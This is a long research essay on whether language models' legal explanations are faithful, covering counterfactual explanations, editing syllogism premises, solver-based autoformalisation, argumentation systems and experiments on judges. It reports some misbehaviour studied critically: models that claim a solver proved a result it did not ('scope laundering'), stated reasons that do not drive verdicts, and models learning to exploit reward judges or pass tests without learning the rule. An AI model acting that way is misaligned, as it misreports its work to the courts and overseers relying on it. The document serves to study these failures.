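An explanation can also name a fact that justified the decision and still leave out what the person needs to know. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial under the rules. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was that the family's assets exceeded the limit. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

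The application fails if the applicant has excessive assets or owns a home. Here both are true, so changing only one leaves the denial in place. Hunter's "what-if" test had the same weakness when either violence or previous convictions was enough to refuse bail.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as useful if changing the facts it mentions could reverse the decision without changing what the person is applying for. If several independent rules justify a denial, the explanation has to cover all of them. The study tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, covering software access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program could calculate the correct decision after any change, so no expert had to judge whether the advice would work.

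When a denial had several reasons, the strongest commercial models' explanations met this standard 92 to 99 per cent of the time, while the worst model's did so 23 per cent of the time. Among explanations that fully described at least one true reason, 37 per cent still left the applicant with a denial. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified these failures no better than chance. A strong model judge could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

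Even reasoning and leading commercial models had trouble with complicated cases. When a case had four or more independent reasons, six of their nine sets of results fell below 80 per cent. Instructing a model to list every applicable rule helped. The standard is generous, because an explanation passes if the facts it mentions could be changed successfully, even if it doesn't tell the applicant how.

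The finding matters for the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested in CK's case. Telling her that she would have passed if she had been ten years older is useful only if no other part of her data would have caused a refusal. But Arunkumar's models explained decisions made by a fixed set of rules, so the study does not show whether a model can accurately explain its own verdict.

### Editing the major premise

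None of these experiments tests the syllogistic prompt that Jiang and Yang introduced in 2023. Sadhu and colleagues' prompt requires a named authority, but not a major premise, a minor premise and a conclusion. *J&H* (2025) organises its tests by the parts of a syllogism, but it puts misleading law in the case file rather than editing a syllogism the model has written. No published study appears to have tested whether the premises in Jiang and Yang's format determine the verdict. There also appears to be no such test of the leading models of late 2026.

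The missing experiment would be fairly simple. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a general method of replacing one step of a model's reasoning and running the model again from that point. For the phone case, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Use the 2023 prompt and save the model's syllogism. Its major premise states that taking property by violence or coercion is robbery, and its verdict is that A committed robbery.
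2. Edit the major premise so that robbery requires property worth at least 1,000 yuan. Remove everything after it and let the model continue. The correct verdict is now that A did not commit robbery.
3. As a comparison, rephrase the original premise without changing its meaning. The verdict should stay the same.
4. As another comparison, set the minimum at 500 yuan. The rule and its wording are now different, but the verdict should again stay the same because the phone is worth 840 yuan.
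5. Restore the original rule and edit the minor premise so that A found the phone. The model should not convict A of robbery.

The researcher would repeat this for many cases and include several unedited runs to measure random variation. The researcher should edit the rule itself, not only its number, because Jiang and Yang's model could cite the wrong article and still reach the correct verdict.

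A model might also resist the edit for a good reason, because the new premise misstates Chinese law and a careful lawyer would correct it. The prompt should therefore say that the case takes place in a fictional country whose statute contains the 1,000-yuan minimum. Bench-Capon's invented welfare benefit had a similar advantage, since the experimenter knew the correct answer. A fictional statute would also prevent the model from relying on remembered judgments.

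If the verdict changed with the edit, that would show that the model can use the written premise, but not that the premise determined its original verdict. The model might have chosen robbery first and then written a rule to fit. To test this, the researcher could ask for a verdict before the model writes anything. If the early and final verdicts nearly always agree, the written syllogism probably contributes little to the verdict, although the model might have applied the same rule internally.

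These experiments are hard to run on commercial models. A researcher can give GPT-5.4 an edited syllogism and tell it to finish the case, but cannot edit its hidden reasoning, where the model may go through the facts again and discard the edited premise before it writes its visible answer.

The closest existing experiment suggests that models would often fail to follow edits to the law or the facts. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on four tasks outside law. In each task, the model first wrote an intermediate result from which a program could calculate the correct answer. In one task, the model marked six to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, then added up the points. The researchers changed some of these marks and prompted the model for a new grade.

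The table shows results for Qwen3-32B. The first figure is the share of cases in which the original answer followed from the model's own intermediate result. The second is the share in which the answer followed both before and after the edit.

| Task | Before the edit | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 85% | 75% |
| Checking factual claims | 85% | 50% |
| Checking statements against tables | 57% | 47% |
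| Predicting the output of a computer program | 66% | 24% |

The model followed the edits best in chemistry grading, where it needed the marks to calculate the grade. It followed them worst when predicting a program's output, perhaps because it could work out the answer from the program and ignore the edited steps. Ordinary robbery cases may be more like predicting a program's output, since a model can often recognise the charge from the facts alone. A fictional statute would make the stated rule harder to ignore.

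Models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. If this holds for legal syllogisms, a lawyer who corrects a model's major premise cannot assume the model will correct its verdict. Stronger instructions helped only a little. Most of the problem disappeared when Somov and colleagues had the models pass the intermediate result to a separate program that calculated the answer.

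## Computing the verdict from the stated premises

Some researchers design legal AI systems from the start to compute the verdict in a separate program, called a solver. A language model translates the law and the facts into formal logic, a step known as autoformalisation, and the solver works out the verdict from that translation alone.

### The phone case in a solver

For the case of the 840-yuan phone, such a system would use T(x) to mean "x takes another person's property", V(x) to mean "x uses violence", C(x) to mean "x uses coercion", and O(x) to mean "x uses another method the article covers". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

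1. The language model translates Article 263 as ∀x (T(x) ∧ (V(x) ∨ C(x) ∨ O(x)) → R(x)).
2. It reads the case file and asserts the facts T(a) and C(a).
3. The solver adds the opposite of the suspected conclusion, ¬R(a), and searches for a way to make all the statements true together. There is none, because T(a) and C(a) meet the conditions of the rule, which then requires R(a). The premises therefore prove that A committed robbery.
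4. The system turns the proof into prose: Article 263 covers anyone who takes property by coercion, A took B's phone by coercion, and A therefore committed robbery.

If a researcher adds the condition that the property must be worth at least 1,000 yuan, robbery no longer follows from the premises, so the solver cannot prove it. The language models, by contrast, often kept their verdicts in the experiments with replaced articles.

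The syllogism in step 4 is faithful by construction because the solver received only the stated premises. The logic programs of the 1980s had the same advantage, but people wrote the rules and classified the facts. If a language model writes the final prose, however, it may misreport the proof, so a fixed template is safer.

The guarantee covers only the deduction. Suppose the translating model asserts C(a) because the file came from Eastgate police station. The solver then correctly derives robbery from an unjustified premise. A is still better off, because A can dispute the claim of coercion with evidence but could not dispute an undisclosed influence. The solver also can't decide whether C(a) is true if A noticed the phone only after the kick. Someone first has to decide whether the vague term covers those facts.

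A solver of this kind also treats every asserted fact as certain. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) sketches a system for self-driving cars that combines a language model with a Bayesian network, which calculates with probabilities. Such a system could account for doubts about a fact when reaching a decision, but the paper offers only a proof of principle.

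### A system for Chinese criminal cases

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, built a system similar to the one in the example. Two language models read the same case, one instructed to maximise conviction and the other acquittal. Each lists facts and articles of the criminal code, and a third model translates the lists into code for Z3, a widely used solver. If the statements contradict each other, Z3 returns a minimal conflicting set for revision. Another model writes the verdict.

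In one case, a repeat offender sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug. The solver tested the drug trafficking clauses from the most to the least severe and arrived at one with a maximum of three years in prison. The system then gave a sentence of two years, while the court had imposed 14 months. The clause explains the three-year limit, but not why the system's sentence was two years.

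The test results suggest that choosing the premises is harder than the deduction. When the system had to find the articles itself, its sentences were off by 17.3 months on average, compared with 16.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. When it received the correct articles, its error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of the eight systems. Chen and colleagues also added facts that should make further articles apply. The solver can use these facts only if the model extracts them. The system found 56.3 per cent of the further articles, and DeepSeek-V3 alone found 55.9 per cent.

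Chen and colleagues credit the solver with much of the system's accuracy, because the error rose to 25.3 months without it. However, the version without the solver has exactly the same three scores as GPT-4o with retrieved articles, so it may lack more than the solver. About 6 per cent of the full system's sentences also failed a check for logical consistency and statutory limits, which should not happen if the solver fully determines the result.

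### Models as solvers and models as translators

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested translation and deduction separately. They used ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract, the premise P, with a statement about the contract, the hypothesis H. The original labels reflect how people would normally interpret the contract, so Wang and colleagues relabelled a subset by strict logic:

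- **Entailment:** P ∧ ¬H is impossible, so the passage guarantees the statement.
- **Contradiction:** P ∧ H is impossible.
- **Neutral:** the passage settles nothing without further assumptions.

One passage limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The hypothesis is neutral because the passage does not establish that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

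Using the stricter definitions, Wang and colleagues changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. Many inferences that a lawyer would accept therefore depend on unstated assumptions. The paper says they relabelled 400 examples, but its totals add up to 500, so they changed between 22 and 27 per cent of the labels. Two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of the labels and mostly disagreed about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. The researchers then added variants that supplied or avoided the missing assumption, for a total of 610 examples.

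They compared several ways of classifying the examples. A model could answer directly. It could also translate the passage and the hypothesis into logic and then report the result itself, as if it had run a solver. Finally, Z3 could calculate the result from the model's translation. The table shows the accuracy of each method and how often the code for Z3 remained unusable after three attempts at repair:

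| Model | Direct answer | Model as solver | Z3 as solver | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

A program that always answered "neutral" would be right 48 per cent of the time. All five models did better when they did the solving themselves than when Z3 solved their translations. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better without it.

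Some of Z3's disadvantage comes from code that did not run. Among GPT-OSS's usable translations, Z3 was right about 64 per cent of the time (60.3/93.9), nearly as often as the model itself. The figures for Claude are unclear, because the reported misclassifications with Z3 total only 12 per cent of the examples, while the accuracy with Z3 implies 25.5 per cent.

The two approaches also make different mistakes. Models answering directly treated a neutral statement as entailed in 12 to 30 per cent of all examples, compared with 1 to 13 per cent when Z3 was used. Z3 instead missed real entailments in 5 to 27 per cent, typically because the translation left out a necessary assumption. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally, although in a criminal court the first resembles convicting someone without proof and the second resembles acquitting someone because the prosecutor forgot to state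 an obvious point.

Wang and colleagues describe four recurring problems:

- **Scope laundering:** The model reports entailment or contradiction as if a solver had found it, but running the code gives "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen without invalid cases.
- **Invented axioms:** The translation contains rules that the contract does not. For a clause on returning materials, one model added permissions and obligations that survive the end of the agreement.
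- **Overlooked constraints:** Z3 correctly finds an entailment or contradiction that the model misses in its own formulas. This was rare, at 0.7 to 4.4 per cent.
- **Faulty code:** The model confuses types of objects, misuses "for every" and "there exists", or mixes two programming languages.

Scope laundering matters most for explanations. In the phone case, a model might write formulas stating that A kicked B and took the phone, but no formula connecting these facts to coercion. If the explanation then stated that the solver had proved robbery, it would look more rigorous than an ordinary syllogism but be false. The remedy is to run the solver and use its result, even if this lowers the accuracy score.

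Invented axioms are harder to prevent. The models were instructed in the translation prompt to write down assumptions from the legal context, but they had no reliable way to tell permissible assumptions from unjustified ones. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" result, and letting a lawyer accept or reject them. In the phone case, the extra assumption could be the premise added in Alexy's method, that taking someone's phone just after kicking them to the ground counts as coercion. Wang and colleagues have not tested this idea, and their results come from one type of contract.

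### Checking a translation of the law

A solver can't check whether its formulas match the statute's meaning, and proof checkers have the same limitation. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave a model feedback from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. More of the model's translations then passed Lean's checks, but nearly half of this gain came from translations that failed a separate test of meaning.

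*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a partial check on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver determines whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed at first. When a model diagnosed which translation was wrong and repaired it, 79 to 86 per cent passed. The best combination, with GPT-5.2 translating and Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosing, reached 91 per cent on traffic rules and 95 per cent on wildlife rules.

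A translation can pass the check and still be wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second translation will probably lack it too, and the two formal versions will agree. A correct translation can also fail, because the mistake may have occurred in a later step. One of the researchers read 25 of the translations without knowing the results and judged 13 of the 14 that passed to be faithful, along with 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four had minor errors. The check seems to help, but the sample is very small.

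The rules that were hard to repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions or a number that depended on something else, as China's threshold for theft does. The method also translates each rule in isolation, so it could miss a limit that another article imposes, as in Zhu's case of multiple thefts.

### The cost of encoding law

These systems need a lot of preparation. Amrollahi and colleagues had to curate a vocabulary for each area of law, which they put at close to 200 predicates (formal terms such as "is on the roadway"). Chen and colleagues built a separate algorithm for each type of case. Someone also has to update the formulas whenever the law changes.

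This work can be expensive for tax law, but language models can now reduce the expense. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the US tax agency's online filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Han and colleagues had language models translate 26 tax forms and their instructions into a Lean program of more than 10,000 lines, with a small function for each box on a form. The system compared the program's results with sample returns box by box, and a model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value.

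They then tested the program on returns that accountants had written separately. GPT-6 alone, with web search, completed 66 per cent of the returns correctly. The program it wrote got 95 per cent right after a single translation and 100 per cent after repair. Other models did less well. Claude Fable 5.1's program reached 72.5 per cent with box-by-box repair and 92.5 per cent with ordinary debugging.

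A program with a perfect score may still contain errors, because the test returns used only about 73 per cent of its alternative paths. Han and colleagues therefore also compared 50 functions by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program. An AI agent proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs for which the other seven gave different results. Six of these differences were Claude's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference program mistakenly gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

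This success will not transfer easily to robbery. Tax forms consist mostly of calculations, and the people who write them have already interpreted the statutes for ordinary taxpayers. Sample returns also give the correct value for every box. Article 263 has no instructions for calculating coercion, and published judgments rarely give an agreed value for each step.

### Verified law as a training reward

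Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose using a formal checker as the source of rewards in reinforcement learning. A model would translate law into an extended version of Catala, a programming language designed for statutes with general rules and exceptions. A small program independent of the model, which they call the kernel, would check the result. For each legal text, the model would write several translations and receive a reward for each:

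- full marks if the program is well formed and passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples
- partial credit if it is well formed but fails
- nothing if it is not well formed.

The proposal differs from *Unilaw-R1* (2025), in which a language model judges whether an answer is legally valid and applies the rules to the facts. Heydari and Leowald argue that a capable model can learn to exploit such a judge, whereas a reward from the kernel is "non-gameable in the relevant sense".

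Heydari and Leowald say they have not tested the proposal. They cite the success of similar training in mathematics and an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code 88.8 per cent of the time. But valid syntax is weak evidence that the code states the right rule. The claim about gaming also seems too strong. A model could pass a limited set of tests by encoding the worked examples and still get the general rule wrong. The kernel would reject a program that broke its constraints, but it cannot check whether the program matches what the legislature meant. They acknowledge this "specification gap" and want experts to review the code alongside the statute.

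For vague terms, the only guarantee is that the argument has the right structure. In an example from US constitutional law, a model has to label each of five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral, and give a reason. The kernel checks that no factor is missing and that the order is correct. In the phone case, the kernel could ensure that the model addressed coercion before convicting A. The answer would still come from the language model, and its stated reason could be as unfaithful as any other chain of thought.

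Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested less ambitious rewards in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They rewarded a model for correct answers and, in separate phases, for features such as citing real statutes and reaching conclusions consistent with them. They dropped each extra reward once it stopped improving results on separate cases, partly because models can learn to earn a reward without reasoning better. On a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.641 to 0.767 after training on written examples, and to 0.779 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the written examples. The model still produced its own verdicts, so these results do not show how well Heydari and Leowald's design would work.

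### Arguments that the other side can attack

Argumentation-based systems also calculate a result from stated premises, but they represent a case as a set of arguments that support or attack each other. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, give the example of Adam, who injured Bob and pleads self-defence. The system starts from three facts: Bob threatened Adam with a weapon, Bob then tried to walk away, and Bob's injuries are much worse than Adam's. Four conditions determine the rest:

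- Adam was in immediate danger if Bob threatened him and did not try to walk away.
- Adam used excessive force if Bob tried to walk away or has much worse injuries.
- Adam acted in self-defence if he was in immediate danger and either did not use excessive force or is not liable.
- Adam is liable if he used excessive force, was not in immediate danger and did not act in self-defence.

Bob tried to walk away, so Adam was not in immediate danger and the self-defence argument fails. Adam used excessive force, so he is liable. Unlike Split-Up's explanations, this one is faithful because, as in a solver's proof, the verdict is computed from the stated premises.

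Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that people can contest such explanations. Adam can attack a particular step or add a counterargument, and the system recalculates the outcome. If a video shows that Bob never tried to walk away, then Adam was in immediate danger and is no longer liable.

This result also exposes a mistake that a lawyer could find by reading the fourth condition. Under that condition, nobody in immediate danger can be liable, however much force they use. But Prajescu and Confalonieri write that Italian law does not excuse a defence that exceeds the attack, and Bob's injuries still show that Adam used excessive force.

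A person or another system must still supply the conditions and the three starting facts. Prajescu and Confalonieri wrote their examples by hand and acknowledge that formal modelling takes considerable effort. If a language model extracted the facts from witness statements, it would be as hard to check how it concluded that Bob tried to walk away as how it found coercion in the phone case. Prajescu and Confalonieri ran no experiment with defendants or judges, so it is unknown whether people would contest decisions more successfully with such a system.

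## Whether a court needs the real reasons or only good ones

A solver guarantees that the verdict follows from the stated premises, but it takes a lot of preparation. A defender of syllogistic prompting can reply that courts do not need this guarantee, because a court has to justify its decision, not report the judge's actual reasoning.

### How a judge decides and how a judge justifies

Like Hart, the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how judges reach decisions from how they justify them. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), he called these the processes of discovery and justification. A chemist may get the idea for a drug from a dream, but clinical trials can still show that the drug works.

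On this view, nothing is wrong with the Eastgate syllogism, even though the model reacted to the name of a police station. A's lawyer can check both premises against the code and the evidence without knowing anything about the model's weights.

The defence works best when the model only writes a draft. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) discusses "simulated judgments", which a language model helps to write while a human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. The judge can then treat the model's syllogism like a barrister's argument, which judges find useful even if the barrister privately believes the client is guilty.

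Bench-Capon, who invented the welfare benefit with six conditions, also holds that in law the explanation matters more than the decision. A judge who decides a new kind of case makes a rule for later ones, and no independent fact shows whether the rule is correct. The rule succeeds if other lawyers find the argument for it convincing and it survives appeal. Neither a high accuracy rate nor a list of influential words can replace that argument. One program for human rights cases produced such a list, which included "court", "January" and "human".

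This supports the demand for good reasons but does not show that they are enough. Bench-Capon was defending programs with explicit rules, which people can inspect for bias. The explanations such programs give are also faithful, so he did not have to choose between good reasons and real ones.

### Thirty-two judges and a general

The American legal realists, including Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn, doubted that judges' opinions reveal their real reasons. They thought judges mostly follow their sense of what is fair on the facts and add the legal rules afterwards. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) share this doubt in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, arguing that judges have to project a certain image to remain legitimate, which makes their opinions poor evidence of their thinking. If so, requiring a machine to give its real reasons would hold it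 to a higher standard than human judges meet.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested this with 32 US federal judges. Each had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was the most senior general of a neighbouring country. He had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was attacking civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

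The two sides agreed on these facts, and that the general had not directed his help specifically at the crimes. They disputed only whether the law on aiding and abetting required such "specific direction". If it did, he had to go free.

The researchers varied two features of the case at random:

- **The defendant:** Horvat, a Croat, expressed deep regret about the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Vuković, a Serb, told the trial court that he only regretted that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.
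- **The precedent:** An earlier decision of the same appeals chamber either mentioned specific direction as a requirement in passing or explicitly rejected it.

Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The study's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's decision, which gives the following totals:

| Version of the case | Judges | Upheld the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 17 | 7 (41%) |
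| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Precedent favours the defence | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Precedent favours the prosecution | 18 | 11 (61%) |

The choice of defendant made a difference of about 45 percentage points, although a general's regret or hatred after the war has no bearing on whether he was guilty. The precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges wrote about the precedent, the statute and the consequences of a strict or lenient rule. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it.

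Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, because their reasons support upholding a conviction they formally overturned. After correction, the rates are 53 and 93 per cent. Chance would still produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from the general's remarks and how much from his nationality, because the two always changed together.

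The written reasons also suggest how a hidden preference can turn into a legal argument. Eleven judges discussed the precedent that rejected specific direction. All five who had Vuković's case followed it, but only three of the six who had Horvat's case did. The other three gave reasons not to, for example that the earlier defendant had been at the scene of the crime, which is a respectable legal point but applied equally to Vuković's case.

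### Larger studies of judges

Later experiments found smaller effects of sympathy. Spamann and colleagues extended the study to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American data. Judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction only nine percentage points more often, a gap that chance would produce about 6 per cent of the time. In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. The original 45-point gap was therefore probably an overestimate, or specific to that group of judges and that case.

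The finding that the law has only a weak effect has held up better. In the seven-country study, changing the precedent changed the rate of upheld convictions by only five or six percentage points, even though one version of the precedent concerned exactly the same facts as the appeal. That difference could be due to chance. Even among judges who discussed the precedent in their reasons, the difference was only about 11 points. Klerman and Spamann likewise found at best weak evidence that the law mattered.

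These experiments resemble those that replaced the article of law in a model's prompt, but the percentages are not comparable. A model can decide the same case under both laws, whereas each judge decided only once. If some judges moved towards conviction and others towards acquittal, the changes would cancel out in the overall percentage. Spamann and colleagues accept that clear precedents decide cases. After the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, every American court followed it.

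### The same appeal before a language model

Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o and varied the defendant and the precedent in the same way. According to Tech.co's *Study*, the model followed the precedent in over 90 per cent of cases. The general's character had no significant effect. This was the opposite of the federal judges' pattern but similar to that of 91 American law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024) tested in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

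Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They had it predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt they told it to take sympathy into account. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude drafted their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), and they edited it. The summary concludes that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few prompts on one model cannot establish that.

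Posner described a follow-up in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the task was to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

These results support the defence of syllogistic prompting. GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the precedent and not on the general's character, which is how a legal argument would present the decision. By this test, the model's reasons were closer to the real influences on its verdicts than the 32 judges' reasons were to the influences on theirs. However, the test covered one irrelevant characteristic in one case, and other models have changed prison sentences in response to a defendant's wealth. Posner himself said it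 was unclear whether a model's stated reasons motivate its decisions. He pointed out that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, without access to the motives behind it.

Posner and Saran do not consider GPT-4o's strictness an advantage. They think experienced judges know when a rule would produce an unjust result, and they compare the model to a student who has not learned this yet. But if the judges had a good reason to treat Horvat leniently, they could have written it down, and a higher court could have considered it. Remorse may be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it is hard to see why it should affect the meaning of "aiding and abetting".

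### Two sound arguments on the same facts

The general's case shows why a good argument may reveal little about the decision. The agreed facts fit two opposed syllogisms.

For conviction:

- Major premise: whoever knowingly gives help that contributes substantially to a war crime is guilty of aiding and abetting it.
- Minor premise: the general knowingly gave such help.
- Conclusion: the general is guilty.

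For acquittal:

- Major premise: nobody is guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime without directing the help specifically at that crime.
- Minor premise: the general did not direct his help specifically at any crime.
- Conclusion: the general is not guilty.

Both deductions are valid and both minor premises are true. The tribunal's statute does not define aiding and abetting, so the major premise needs an argument from precedent or purpose, and lawyers can supply one for either side. The defence argued that a broad rule would criminalise leaders who merely give an ally military aid. The prosecution replied that almost any help has some lawful use, so a narrow rule would let nearly everyone escape. The tribunal's judges disagreed too. The appeals chamber acquitted the Serbian general Momčilo Perišić, whose case the experiment imitates, and another panel of the same chamber later rejected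 the reasoning at length.

A follower of Wasserstrom can accept all this, because on that view a court may give either answer when the law leaves room for two, as long as it defends its choice. But a hidden influence can do the most damage in these cases. Suppose a model writes the first syllogism for every general like Vuković and the second for every general like Horvat. Each judgment would be sound by itself, and a lawyer who read only one could not find the bias.

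An experimenter could find bias in a model by changing the name and the remarks in the file and running the model again. This is much easier than testing judges, who would remember the first version. Bias may therefore be easier to detect in a model than in a judge, but the evidence comes from the second run, not from the syllogism.

A language model can also write either syllogism on request within seconds, so a good argument for conviction is weak evidence that the argument led to the conviction. Human lawyers can argue both sides too, but they take longer.

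### Relying on the reasons in the next case

People also use a court's reasons to predict what it will do next. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a statute that allows 15 days for an appeal. A lawyer is in hospital and files on day 16. A formalist judge would dismiss the appeal because the statute contains no exception. Another judge would accept it because of the purpose of the deadline and the right of access to a court.

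Suppose a model dismisses an appeal filed a day late and cites the lack of an exception, but its decision depended on how weak the appeal looked. The next lawyer who files a day late will expect to lose. If that appeal looks strong, the model may accept it and cite access to justice. Both judgments would be defensible, but the reason given in the first would have misled the second lawyer.

Judges can mislead people in this way too, but Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a judge's published reasons also inform later decision-makers who use the case as a precedent. They can follow the stated rule even if it was not the first judge's real motive. A model's weights do not change when it produces a judgment, so somebody has to include the earlier decision in the next prompt for the model to use it. GPT-4o's behaviour in the war crimes case suggests that a model might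 then follow that decision.

### Appeal, recusal and personal responsibility

Legal systems rely on rules about who may judge, as well as on what judges write. Frederik Harhoff, a Danish judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, criticised its recent acquittals in a private letter to friends that became public. *Judicial Decision-Making in the International Criminal Courts* (2015) reports that a majority of a panel of his colleagues found him not impartial, because he had shown a bias in favour of conviction. The test was whether a reasonable and informed observer would fear bias, so Harhoff could not have passed it by promising to write a sound judgment.

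A judge's motives can be a reason for disqualification, whatever arguments the judge can give. This is a serious problem for the view that only the justification matters. Wisconsin's rule against relying on improper factors in sentencing and the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" also concern what really influenced a decision.

Appeals also affect people and models differently. A judge whose reasoning is rejected by a higher court will remember it and may want to avoid another reversal. A model's behavior doesn't change after a reversal unless its developer retrains it or a user changes the prompt, and it has no career or reputation to lose. Posner argues that judges belong to a complex institution that would be hard to reproduce artificially. He wants a person to decide even a case so close that a coin toss could settle it, so that others can argue about the choice.

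These safeguards can still apply if a judge uses a model's draft. A judge who checks both premises and considers the opposing syllogism can take responsibility for the result, and how the model arrived at its proposal then matters much less. If the judge only signs the draft, the judgment may give reasons that influenced neither the judge's decision nor the model's output.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these happened. In February 2026 a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in his work on a case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their decisions. A judge could prevent that impression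 by keeping quiet about using AI, which would make it even harder to find out whether the judge or the AI did the reasoning.

### The same standard for people and machines

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) recommend that AI systems, for now, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. They leave open whether a different standard will be better in future.

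Doshi-Velez and colleagues reviewed American law and found that it requires explanations only in some situations. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a badly designed product regardless of why it chose the design, and couples can divorce without giving a reason. Because explanations take time and effort, the researchers would normally require one only if the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect an error. The stakes and the decision-maker's incentives can raise suspicion even when the result looks proper.

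When the law does demand an explanation, it usually concerns whether and how certain factors affected the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want an explanation to answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

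They consider this technically feasible for AI in general, though sometimes burdensome. It does not require an account of every calculation inside the system.

A sound syllogism produced by a syllogistic prompt meets this standard only if it is also faithful, because all three questions are about what influenced the decision. Judges also write legal arguments, and the reasons given by the judges in the 2016 experiment did not meet the standard either. Nobody could learn from those reasons that Horvat might have lost if he had been Vuković. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards.

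Holding AI to "the same standard" as people can mean asking for what the law is meant to find out from people, or only for what people manage to provide. The first is more useful for AI because a court can rerun a model with a different defendant. Judges cannot repeat a case in this way, but accepting less from a model for that reason would give up one of the few ways in which a model's decisions are easier to explain than a judge's.

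How much a court needs a faithful account depends on what people want to do with the reasons:

| Purpose of the reasons | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the law supports the result | Sound justification | Others can check the premises and the deduction |
| Reviewing the legal argument on appeal | Sound justification | The higher court can examine the stated rule and its application |
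| Guiding later courts | Sound justification | Later judges can follow the published rule whatever the original motive was |
| Correcting factual mistakes | Both | A wrong fact may have affected the verdict without appearing in the argument |
| Detecting bias | Faithful account | A biased decision-maker can give a sound argument for each verdict |
| Predicting the same system's next verdict | Faithful account | The stated rule may not have affected the verdict |
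| Holding someone responsible | Both | A person has to defend the result, and others need to know what part the system played |
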